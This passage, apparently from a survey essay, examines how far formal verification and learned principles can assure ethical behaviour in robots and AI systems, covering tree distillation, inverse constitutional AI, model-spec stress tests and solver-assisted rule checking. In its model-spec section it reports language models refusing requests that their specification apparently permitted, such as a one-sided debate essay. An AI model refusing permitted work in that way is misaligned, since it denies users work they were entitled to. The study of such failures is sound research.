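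A tree can also inherit its network's faults. The network that kept the cart in place earned a perfect score, but neither it nor the tree extracted from it was stable in the sense engineers require. To get the stable tree in the table, Bastani and colleagues had to use a conventional engineering controller as the teacher instead of the network.

### Does the proof transfer to the network?

Later researchers extended extraction to groups of agents, as in *MAVIPER* (2022). Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied it to teams of simulated drones that search for three targets on a grid and communicate in a code they have learned. They extracted a decision tree from each drone's network, translated the trees into a model for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, and checked 18 properties of a five-drone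 team. The trees satisfied 16, including all five safety properties. PRISM calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision during a run, below the limit of 1%.

The trees matched the networks on 97.9% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal proved a bound on how much this lets them conclude about the networks:

chance that the network fails ≤ chance that the tree fails + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps in a run and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network differ. The bound assumes that any single disagreement could lead to a failure. With 200 steps and a 2.1% disagreement rate, H × ε is 4.2. No probability can be greater than 1, so the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Proving that the network's collision risk is below 1% would require the tree to differ from it on only about one decision in 29,000, a rate 600 times lower than the one they achieved.

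They therefore simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. This is reassuring, but the researchers could have tested the networks this way without extracting any trees. The extraction does help explain the result. Only 7% of the disagreements happened when one drone was close to another, so few of them could have caused a collision.

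The result for the trees also depends on approximations, because the model replaces some of the drones with statistical averages from 1,000 recorded runs. Farooq and Iqbal say that the worst-case error from this would leave the collision risk well below 1% for a team of seven. This is inconsistent with their own figures, since an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs of drones could add 1.68 points to the risk.

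### What replacing the network costs

If the trees flew the drones themselves, nobody would need to show that the results transfer to the networks. In PRISM's model, the trees have a 43.8% chance of finding all three targets in time, while the networks succeeded 48.2% of the time in simulation. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with 9,757 nodes for a simulated running robot, and it earned about 4% less reward than the network (4,014 against 4,189). On their simpler tasks, the trees did no worse than the networks.

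A hospital might gladly accept this loss in exchange for a proof. The alternative is to verify the network directly, which becomes harder as networks grow, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). But there is little evidence on the size of the loss. The drone figures compare a model of the trees with a simulation of the networks, so they only estimate what the drones would lose by switching to trees. The running robot's tree had a 4% loss, but Bastani and colleagues didn't verify that tree.

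Large trees are also hard to read, and each drone's tree contains about 1,800 questions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a computer can always list the conditions that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people can't work through a deep tree.

None of these networks judged right and wrong, and replacing one that does would probably take more work. The drones' trees reached 97.9% fidelity only because the researchers designed 50 features for them, such as the distance to the nearest target. Trees that used the drones' raw observations matched the networks on 78.2% of decisions. To replace Delphi with a tree, someone would have to list the features that matter morally, such as competence or consent, and, as with GenEth's scores, a person or another network would have to find them in each sentence.

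### Principles in plain language

A language model can describe the relevant features in words, without anyone listing them beforehand. Developers often train language models on *preferences*, which they collect by showing someone two answers to a question and asking which is better. In *constitutional AI*, a language model makes these choices instead, following a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. Their method starts with the choices, which can come from people or from an AI system, and looks for a short constitution that lets a language model reconstruct as many of them as possible. It has five steps:

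1. Show a language model each pair of answers and the choice between them, and ask for principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Group the principles that have similar meanings.
3. Pick one principle at random from each group.
4. Ask the model which answer each principle favours in each pair, or whether the principle is irrelevant.
5. Discard principles that don't help to reconstruct the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and keep the best of the rest.

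The 10% threshold, which users can change, avoids principles that are too specific to be useful elsewhere. But it could also remove important moral principles. If only one pair in 50 concerned a competent patient's refusal, the method would discard a principle protecting such refusals, even if that principle explained the choice in every such pair.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on four sets of preferences. The first set contained artificial choices that followed known rules, such as "prefer cats over dogs", and the recovered principles often closely matched those rules.

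The second, AlpacaEval, has 648 pairs judged by people. Language models already agree with most of these judgements, so a constitution can increase agreement only a little. The researchers also reversed every choice to see whether a constitution could lead a model to go against its usual preferences. With a constitution learned from half of the reversed pairs, the model matched 61% of the choices in the other half, compared with 34% without one. Guessing would have matched 50%. At 61%, the constitution would fail to reproduce 3,900 of 10,000 choices, while a tree with 98% fidelity would fail to reproduce 200.

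The other two collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, include choices by many people. Findeis and colleagues learned separate constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users and for two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. Each constitution fitted its own user or group better than the other. But the samples were small, with only 9 and 12 choices from the two users, so they tested these constitutions on the same choices they had learned them from.

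Some of the recovered principles are ones nobody would deliberately adopt. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to almost every pair in Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and predicted about 57% of the choices. A network trained on the same data may pick up the same bias without anyone noticing. This result doesn't show that people consciously prefer long-winded answers. Findeis and colleagues stress that very different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show why people made those choices.

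They also say that a neural network trained on the preferences may be the better option when accuracy is critical. They found that the constitutions did better than such a network with the small amounts of data in their tests, but expect that a network with far more data could outperform the constitutions.

A constitution also can't replace a neural judge the way a tree can, because a language model still has to interpret it. On the reversed AlpacaEval choices, GPT-4o improved with the constitutions, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same ones, so the verdicts depend on both the constitution and the model. A solver can't check the constitution either, because its terms have no formal definitions. For example, the solver can't determine whether "prefer concise answers" contradicts "prefer detailed answers", and people might disagree about that too.

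### Searching for contradictions by testing

Many commercial language models are trained on principles of this kind, but their developers write the principles. A developer's *model specification* sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in these specifications by generating situations in which values conflict.

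The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced more than 300,000 varied scenarios. Twelve models from four companies responded to them, and another model rated how strongly each response favoured or opposed each value. In more than 70,000 scenarios, the responses differed substantially across most of the models.

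Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, because disagreement between models from different companies might only mean that the companies want different things. A majority vote of three language models decided whether each response complied. All five responses broke the specification in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the models disagreed strongly with each other. If five very different responses all break the specification, there may be no response that satisfies it.

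Zhang and colleagues examined some of these scenarios and found apparent contradictions. For example, the specification includes an instruction to assume that users have good intentions and a restriction on dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, helping may violate the restriction and refusing may violate the instruction.

This is weaker evidence than a solver provides, because a solver that reports a conflict has ruled out every possible response, while this test rules out only the five the models gave. The judges are also unreliable. One found problems in 48% of responses, and the other two in about 36%. Their agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one scenario, a user wanted her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined.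 One judge classed the refusal as allowed by the specification, while another classed helping as required. The fault could lie in the response, the specification or the judge.

Looking for disagreement also misses problems when every model responds the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although Zhang and colleagues read the specification as requiring models to present any side of a debate. Only the compliance check could catch this case. These results are for models from 2025, and OpenAI may have corrected some of the problems since.

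### Language models as assistants to a solver

People can also keep their rules in a formal language, use a language model to help write and repair them, and check the result with a solver. Researchers have tried this with SLEEC rules, which lawyers, ethicists and others write for robots.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to supply common sense that the solver lacks. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to send the user a warning. The robot can't do both effectively, but the solver finds no conflict because it treats the two actions as unrelated symbols. The researchers asked GPT-4 which terms in a set of rules exclude, imply or must precede one another, and it identified this pair as contradictory.

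They then applied the method to the nine systems and 233 rules they had already checked with N-Check. The language model proposed 103 relations between terms, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 of them. With these added, the solver found 13 new faults. Seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts, in which the robot could never obey a rule when it applied. N-Check had found no vacuous conflicts in these systems, at least partly because the solver did not know what the terms meant.

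The 50 rejected relations had already passed a logical filter. If the language model outputs both that closing a door happens before locking it and that closing a door always locks it, the filter drops the second relation. It can't detect a false relation that is consistent with the others. For a car that makes way for emergency vehicles, people rejected 19 of the 25 proposed relations. In a second experiment, on a health app and a robot for people with dementia, they accepted only 64 of 145.

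Accepting a false relation could do harm. Suppose one rule requires the robot to call a nurse after a fall, and another requires it to tell the family. If the language model wrongly proposed that calling a nurse always informs the family, and the experts accepted this, the solver would report the second rule as redundant. Someone might then delete it, and nobody would tell the family. The experts were co-authors who worked separately from the developers, as in the N-Check study. Less careful reviewers might let more errors through.

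When a checker finds a conflict, it outputs a counterexample that most lawyers or ethicists would struggle to read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that uses a language model to explain the counterexample in ordinary language and suggest two repairs. The user chooses one and runs the checker again.

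Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each repaired one set of rules with the tool and another without it. The researchers had deliberately put four faults in each set. With the tool, both groups fixed all four within the 25-minute limit, one group in half that time. Without it, each group fixed two before time ran out. Both groups used the tool first, so tiredness may have slowed them later, although practice would have had the opposite effect. Participants also reported that some of the suggested rules had incorrect syntax.

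The checker catches bad syntax and any conflict that remains after a repair, so these mistakes by a language model do little damage. But it will accept a repair that ends a conflict by removing a protection, such as the rule that the robot must call for help after a fall. The same is true of repairs that people devise.

Neither study used a language model to translate norms from English into formal rules, so neither measures how often such translations are wrong. But we can work out which errors a solver could detect. Suppose the norm is that the robot must not share a patient's data without her consent.

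| Error in the formal rule | Can the software detect it? |
|---|---|
| It has incorrect syntax | Yes |
| It conflicts with another rule | Yes, if the solver has the relations between their terms |
| It uses a new name for an action that another rule already names | No, unless someone adds that the names mean the same thing |
| It forbids sharing only after the patient withdraws her consent | Only if someone has listed sharing without ever asking her as undesirable |
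| It forbids sharing when she has consented, instead of when she hasn't | Only if someone has listed a behaviour that it wrongly allows or forbids |

The last two rules can be perfectly consistent with the rest of the set.

A solver can still help people find mistranslations. If two language models translate the same sentence independently, the solver can look for a situation where their formulas disagree, as it can with two learned principles. Here it might find a case where nobody has asked a patient for consent, and one formula forbids sharing her data while the other allows it. A nurse or a lawyer can judge that case without reading either formula. If both models make the same mistake, though, the formulas will be equivalent and the solver will find no such case.

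## What does a proof about an ethical rule leave unproved?

A mistranslated norm can pass every check because a solver works only on the formula it receives. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) attribute the difficulty of verifying AI to the inputs a verifier needs, including a model of the system and a precisely stated property. People supply both and can get either wrong. An ethical rule also contains predicates, such as "consents" or "is in danger", and something outside the proof has to decide when they apply. These weaknesses affect both hand-written and learned rules, though not always in the same way.

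### Agreeing on values is not enough

Dennis and Fisher reject the argument that a system is correct by construction if its designers ask the people affected which values matter and in what order, write the answers down explicitly, and get everyone to sign off on the result. They cite a mistake in one of their own systems as evidence.

The system was a smart home that followed the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, the good must outweigh the bad, and the bad must be neither intended nor a means to the good. In the example, a fire breaks out in the dark. The house can turn on the lights, try to evacuate people, do both or do neither. People can leave only if they can see. Having the lights on counts as −1 because it uses electricity, and people's safety counts as +10.

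The designers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone, but it didn't. People needed the lights to see their way out and be safe, but the lights used electricity, which had a negative value in the model. Using electricity was therefore a bad means to a good end, which the principle forbids. Each entry in the model looks reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed the result, as they had. The designers couldn't agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards counting the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to anyone's safety.

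That repair may not be enough, because the principle, as they formalise it, also requires the agent to intend at least one consequence with a positive value. In their simplified model, the house intends the lights to be on and the people to leave, but only safety has a positive value, and it isn't on the list of intended consequences. The principle would still forbid the evacuation until someone changed that too.

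Both faults come to light if someone checks the property "whenever there is a fire, the house evacuates". Dennis and Fisher sort the ethical properties they have verified into two categories:

- **Correct implementation.** The program carries out its ethical theory properly, which often means that it always chooses the least unethical option. For a robot governed by Asimov's laws, a model checker tried every way of ranking two or three tasks under each law. It proved that the robot breaks the third law only when every alternative breaks the first or second.
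- **Correct rules.** The program does what people think it should in a particular scenario. For an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, a model checker tried every combination of four possible sites. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available.

The smart home applied its principle correctly, so a check of the implementation would have found nothing wrong. The problem appears only in the fire scenario, where people had to decide what the right answer was. Dennis and Fisher say that checking a principle against such scenarios is closer to validation than to verification.

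### Checking a learned rule against its own cases

The fire scenario was a useful test of the smart home because the home's rules came from a general theory and people judged the scenario separately. An induced rule, however, is learned from the judged scenarios. If those scenarios are the only record of what people want, checking the rule against them is circular. The algorithm guarantees that the rule agrees with the ethicist's judgments, even mistaken ones, and the check can't reveal anything that the cases leave out.

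Researchers who verify neural networks have the same problem when labelled examples are their only standard of correctness, an approach that *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls "data as specification". New inputs often lie far from any labelled example, and some labels are wrong. With ethical rules, people can at least state part of what they want. A hospital can require that a robot never override a competent patient's refusal, and it need not say what the robot should do in every other case.

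An independent property could come from the law, from a professional code, or from experts who didn't judge the training cases. In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi used experts to check hand-written rules for a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The rules rate the severity of her condition and her mental state, work out the risk of physical harm, and have the robot accept her refusal, try again later or try again now. The rules passed structural checks for gaps, contradictions, loops and redundancy, but comparing them with a separate model based on domain experts' advice showed that they left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. The structural checks could not have found this omission, because those consequences appeared nowhere in the rules.

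The experts' model also had a fault, because its own rules could never pass one of its two test cases. That case still failed after Dyoub and Lisi added the missing parts, which made the repaired rules the same as the experts' rules. The test case required a confidence above 0.7 that the robot should try again later, and they calculated 0.64. (Their stated formula gives 0.51, but they left out one rule's certainty factor.) The conclusion depends on a chain of two rules, each with a certainty of 0.8, so its confidence can't exceed 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 even if every fact about the patient is certain.

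Independent standards can also disagree. Under the experts' rules, if a patient with a severe condition and a good mental state refuses treatment, the robot should try again later. Anderson and colleagues, however, judged that when a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, a health worker should accept his decision. A rule learned from their judgement would presumably fail a check against the experts' rules, and the failure wouldn't show who was right.

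Dennis and Fisher expect some future machines to adapt to their users' values as they learn them. They suggest that such a machine should recheck its ethics against standard scenarios and report any preference that appears contrary to standard ethics. Rechecking avoids the circularity only if the scenarios come from someone other than those users.

### When the predicates are wrong

A solver takes predicates as given, so its proof doesn't show that they match the facts. Adedeji and colleagues, for instance, used a solver to prove that their rules never allow a system to collect data without valid consent. But a form, sensor, network or person has to establish whether consent is valid. If the software counts a box ticked by accident as valid consent, the system will collect the data and the proof will still be correct.

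Small error rates add up, as with the robot that strayed into forbidden corridors. Suppose a robot provably stops whenever its detector reports a person at risk, but the detector misses a person at risk once in 1,000 situations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss over 1,000 such situations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and the proof of the rule does not reduce it. Getting that chance below 1% would require a detector that misses no more than about one person at risk in 100,000. By the rule of thumb given earlier, demonstrating this would take about 300,000 tests without a miss.

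Real errors are often not independent. The detector might instead always miss one patient in 1,000, perhaps because she uses an unusual wheelchair, and never miss anyone else. On a ward of 20 patients who each face 50 risky situations, the chance of any miss is about 2%. But if such a patient is on the ward, the detector misses her all 50 times. In both examples, the average number of misses is one.

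Induced rules have another weak point, because an ethicist scores the training cases by hand but software has to score new situations. In GenEth's sixth driving case, scoring the harm prevented one degree too low would change the verdict from taking control to a tie.

A network that learns predicates can also give them the wrong meanings without making visible mistakes. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. In an example from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), a network detects whether a road scene contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and an explicit rule makes the car stop for either. If training corrects only the decision to stop, the network can label pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision in every possible scene. The mislabelling becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed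 to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance could then fail to stop for pedestrians.

Correct decisions reveal little about whether the network labels scenes correctly. The car must stop if a scene contains a pedestrian, a red light or both. When a scene contains neither, the network must report neither, or the car would stop unnecessarily. In each of the other three kinds of scene, the network can report a pedestrian, a red light or both, and the car will still stop. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of using the labels lead to correct decisions, but only one labels every scene correctly.

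*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) warns that such errors undermine formal verification that relies on the learned concepts. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) proposes making the network uncertain about concepts it may have mixed up. When shown a pedestrian, for example, the network might assign equal probability to "pedestrian" and "red light". It still can't distinguish the two, but people can see which concepts they shouldn't reuse. These errors can occur even when the rule is correct and written by hand, as it was in the driving example.

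### Terms that come in degrees

Some predicates are vague even when every measurement is accurate. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces yes-or-no answers with degrees in the rule about opening the curtains. In its example, a user assigns 0.4 to a top, 0.5 to trousers or a skirt and 1 to a dress, and she counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so she is dressed. The robot also combines her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature into a distress score between 0 and 1. If she is undressed, it opens the curtains only when the score is above 0.6.

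This makes the vagueness explicit and lets users set some of the values themselves, but someone still has to choose the thresholds. Assadi and Inverardi chose 0.6 because, they say, high distress is dominant above that score. Their formula is a weighted average in which medium distress counts as 0.5 and high distress as 0.8. If no other level applies, the score must exceed 0.65 for high distress to outweigh medium. Their example user scores 0.635, so the robot could open her curtains while she is undressed, even though her distress is closer to medium than to high.

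The method for deciding whether she is dressed has a similar problem. It adds up only distinct values, so that extra pairs of socks don't count. If a user gave tops and trousers 0.4 each, the method would count 0.4 only once and classify her as undressed even when she was wearing both. A solver could find this fault if someone specified that wearing a top and trousers should count as being dressed.

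A solver could also prove that the robot never opens the curtains for an undressed user whose score is 0.6 or less. But a slightly inaccurate blood pressure reading might move the score from 0.59 to 0.61 and reverse the decision. Accurate readings can mislead too, because a person's heart also beats faster after exercise.

### When the world model is wrong

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump say that formal verification gives guarantees only relative to the chosen specification and world model. They propose using explicit ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, from its training examples to its choice of actions. The name refers to Alan Turing's suggestion to educate a child-like machine instead of programming an adult one. So far, the proposal consists of a design and a small program that compares actions.

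The program receives a list of possible actions and the properties that each one violates. Every property has a numerical priority. The paper's illustration uses these: protecting life 100, avoiding serious harm 90, respecting autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The numbers only set an order, so they don't mean that protecting life is twice as important as truthfulness. To compare two actions, the program finds the highest priority at which their number of violations differs. If an action has fewer violations at that priority, the program ranks that action higher.

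If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life and lying violates truthfulness. The program chooses the lie but still records it as a violation, so nobody has to write an exception to the rule against lying. Designers can also make a property hard. The program then rejects any action that violates that property if an alternative violates no hard property.

When two actions have the same violations at every priority, the program reports the case as undecided. A person can then decide, or the designers can add a property that distinguishes the actions. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty.

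But the program can also give a definite answer when it lacks important information. It records only whether an action violates a property, so endangering ten people counts the same as endangering one. If telling the truth endangers ten people and lying endangers one, the two actions tie on life. Truthfulness then breaks the tie, and the program ranks the action that endangers ten people higher. Drechsler and Plump describe the scheme as intentionally simple and say that later versions could account for quantitative risk.

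The world model can matter as much as the priorities. When the man refuses a life-saving antibiotic, the robot overrides him if the model classifies accepting his refusal as endangering his life, because life ranks above autonomy. If the model attributes the danger to his illness, accepting his refusal violates nothing, so the robot accepts it. The program reasons correctly in both cases. Drechsler and Plump give a similar example, in which an assistant puts misleading emotional pressure on a user. The program can't identify this as manipulation if the model has classified it as something else.

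With a learned rule, an error in the world model can affect the rule as well as the proof. Suppose corridor D was closed for repairs while the porters in the earlier example made their five trips, but the learner's map shows it as open. The learner infers that D is forbidden, and a check based on the same map confirms that the robot obeys the ban and can still reach the ward. If the rule were hand-written, the wrong map might still invalidate the proof, but it couldn't have created the ban.

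### What a conditional proof is worth

A proof that rests on assumptions still narrows down where an error can be. For example, a robot might override a competent patient's refusal despite a proof that it never does so when it believes the patient is competent. If the robot logged the patient as "not competent", investigators can concentrate on how it made that assessment. If it logged "competent", the running system must differ from the one in the proof.

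The proof also makes the remaining risk easier to estimate. If the robot misjudges competence in at most one refusal in 1,000, and the world departs from the model in at most one in 2,000, then wrongful overrides happen in at most 1.5 refusals per 1,000, whether or not the errors are independent. But the estimate needs upper limits on both error rates, and researchers have developed ways of finding these mostly for physical perception.

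A *perception contract* is a limit on a perception system's errors that is tight enough to support a proof about the whole system. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), earlier researchers built such contracts from data for lane-keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead calculates the weakest assumption about a network's outputs that would keep the system safe. Proving that the network meets this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks its outputs while the system runs. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) points out that contracts can't be used to determine how safe a system is when its perception fails to meet them.

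Other methods calculate the probability of failure. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They replaced its camera and neural network with a simple probabilistic model based on how often the network mistook one situation for another in a set of images. A model checker can analyze this simpler model, but the measured frequencies may differ from the true ones.

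Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for that uncertainty. They studied a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle, using the following method:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bands, and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each band.
2. Widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a band.
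3. Use a model checker to find the lowest and highest chances of stopping safely that are compatible with these intervals.

Being 95% confident about 20 bands at once requires 99.75% confidence in each. In a driving simulator, the car crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so it stopped safely about 34% of the time. The calculated range was consistent with this result for every band width that Cleaveland and colleagues tried. An earlier method that used the measured detection rates without intervals never produced a range that contained the true figure. The proof assumes that step 2 widens the intervals enough. Cleaveland and colleagues say this was largely true in their tests, but they haven't proved it in general.

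These limits may no longer apply when the surroundings change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) therefore use new data to estimate the probability that the model behind a proof still fits. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. Under the original conditions, confidence in the model was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where the estimates were biased, the agent succeeded between 2.5% and 50.5% of the time, and confidence fell to zero. Smaller changes might be harder to detect, and Peper and colleagues left them out because they couldn't tell conclusively whether the model still applied. Their overall confidence figure is a median over the agent's possible positions, so confidence could be much lower in some of them.

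Monitors can check during use whether the environment still matches a proof's assumptions. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains that developers can't confirm assumptions about an environment until they know what it will be. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that makes a safe stop if its surroundings no longer match the model used in its proof, such as when another vehicle is too close. But a monitor that relies on the same detector as the vehicle won't raise an alarm about anything the detector misses.

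It's much harder to apply any of these methods to a predicate such as "competent". Cleaveland and colleagues could compare the detector's reports with the obstacle's true position, but researchers would have to compare a competence classifier with people's judgements. If two doctors disagree about 10% of patients, the classifier must contradict one of them in each of those cases. Its average error rate against the two doctors is therefore at least 5%, which is 50 times the error rate of the detector that missed one person in 1,000.

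## Do explicit learned principles restore inspectability?

A hospital that can prove little about a learned rule might still prefer it to a neural judge, because people can read the rule. A principle is *inspectable* if people can read it, foresee its verdicts and find its errors. Anderson and Anderson claim this advantage for GenEth. When a machine acts on a GenEth principle, it can report which clauses favoured the action. People can trace each clause to the judged cases it was learned from, and use those cases to justify the action by analogy. The Andersons say that the models produced by some statistical methods, in contrast, have almost no explanatory power.

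Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, respond to the suggestion that AI systems could become ethical by inferring a reward function from people's behaviour. They argue that a system has to represent norms explicitly, because people and machines need this for moral reasoning and even for basic social coordination. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, says that agents programmed in logic are readable, verifiable and explainable "by design" (or almost), since a logical proof is easy to turn into an explanation in ordinary language.

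Suppose a care robot wrongly overrides a patient's refusal. If it runs on explicit clauses, a nurse can find the clause responsible and have someone change it. If it runs on a reward function made of thousands of numbers, she has nothing to point to. For the explicit clauses to help her in this way, five things must be true:

1. People can read the principle.
2. They can foresee its verdicts.
3. They can find its errors.
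4. A correction has the effect they intended.
5. The agent acts on the principle they read.

People can read GenEth's driving principle, which has five short clauses and names the duties in each. The other four conditions are harder to meet.

### Foreseeing verdicts

The Andersons' plain-language summary of the driving principle is roughly that staying in lane matters, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver might be trying to save a life. Suppose a driver is about to hit an empty parked car and nobody is in danger. Taking control is four degrees better on collisions, two degrees worse on autonomy and otherwise no different. A reader of the summary would expect the car to take control, but the clauses produce a tie, because the collision clause favours taking control and the last clause, which sets no minimum for collisions, favours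 leaving the driver alone.

The collision clause can never make an action win. A check of all 18,225 combinations shows that whenever only this clause favours an action, another clause favours the alternative. It can only stop an action that is worse on collisions from ranking higher. A reader can't learn this from the clause alone, because its effect depends on the other four.

Larger sets of rules have many more interactions. The driver monitor that Feng and colleagues checked has 28 rules, and each of its conflicts involved two or three of them. Someone looking for conflicts by hand would have to check 378 pairs and 3,276 groups of three.

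Temporal formulas can be hard to read even one at a time. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a talk on robot planning in which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to temporal logic. They surveyed 29 researchers with some experience of the logic and three successive classes of students (90, 57 and 11 people). Researchers and students made similar errors when translating formulas into English, writing formulas, and judging whether a particular run satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when writing formulas.

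One of the survey's formulas has the form "(eventually p) implies (always p)". A norm of a similar form might be "(eventually she consents) implies (always the robot shares her data)". Here "always" covers the whole run from the beginning, so if she is going to consent on Friday, the robot must already share her data on Monday. The norm is easy to misread as saying that the robot shares her data once she has consented. The formula for that intended norm is "always: (she consents) implies (always the robot shares her data)".

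### Finding errors

Inspecting a rule means thinking about every run it allows. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this with signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to the operators described earlier. The 62 participants included members of the public and people who already knew formal methods. Each saw a map from a game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how a robot could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

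Participants judged 30 specifications each and got 45% right on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%.

Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Neither the length of a specification nor its depth of nesting had a significant effect, although the longest had only 49 symbols. People who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but the 13 most familiar with them were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

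The errors were also mostly the dangerous kind, because participants were usually right about specifications that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A hospital reviewer who did the same would approve a rule after picturing one case in which the robot followed it and behaved well.

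Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. Fifty-five people took part in a similar game with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group just answered. The other two had to produce three winning runs before approving a specification, or one losing run before rejecting it, and for one of these groups, software also checked that the runs obeyed the specification. The average scores were 62% for the group that just answered, 66% for the group that produced runs without the software check, and 67% for the group that had it. These differences were not statistically significant, and producing examples roughly doubled the time people took.

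A specification is unsafe if even one run that obeys it loses, so three winning runs can't show that it is safe. When a specification allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have produced runs that obeyed it. They understood the specification well enough to follow it, but missed how it could lead to a loss. One participant described a better strategy of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

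This suggests that reviewers should look for counterexamples instead of voting on whether a rule seems acceptable. Suppose each of nine reviewers has an independent 40% chance of noticing that a rule allows harm. A majority will notice the problem only about 27% of the time. But if any reviewer who notices it can convince the others by showing them a harmful run, the group will catch it about 99% of the time.

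People may also miss a mistake in a simple, transparent model while using it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features or eight, and some people saw how it calculated the price while others saw only the result. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

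People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, which supports the idea that the results of small, explicit rules are easier to predict. The model overpriced one test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. But people who could see this calculation corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high. In the last experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself.

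None of these experiments used ethical rules, and most of the participants had no expertise in the task. A nurse reading rules about her own ward might do better. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' study, in which teams wrote rules for robots in their own fields, reviewed them together and still missed dozens of faults. The experiments also don't show that learned rules are harder to read than hand-written ones, since a reader faces the same text either way. Siu and colleagues mainly object that researchers assume, without testing it, that people can understand such rules. They found 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

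### Tracing clauses to cases

Readers who can't foresee everything a clause does may want to know why it is there. Someone who writes a rule by hand can give a reason for it. GenEth instead links clauses to cases, and its principle for driving is small enough that readers can check what those links establish.

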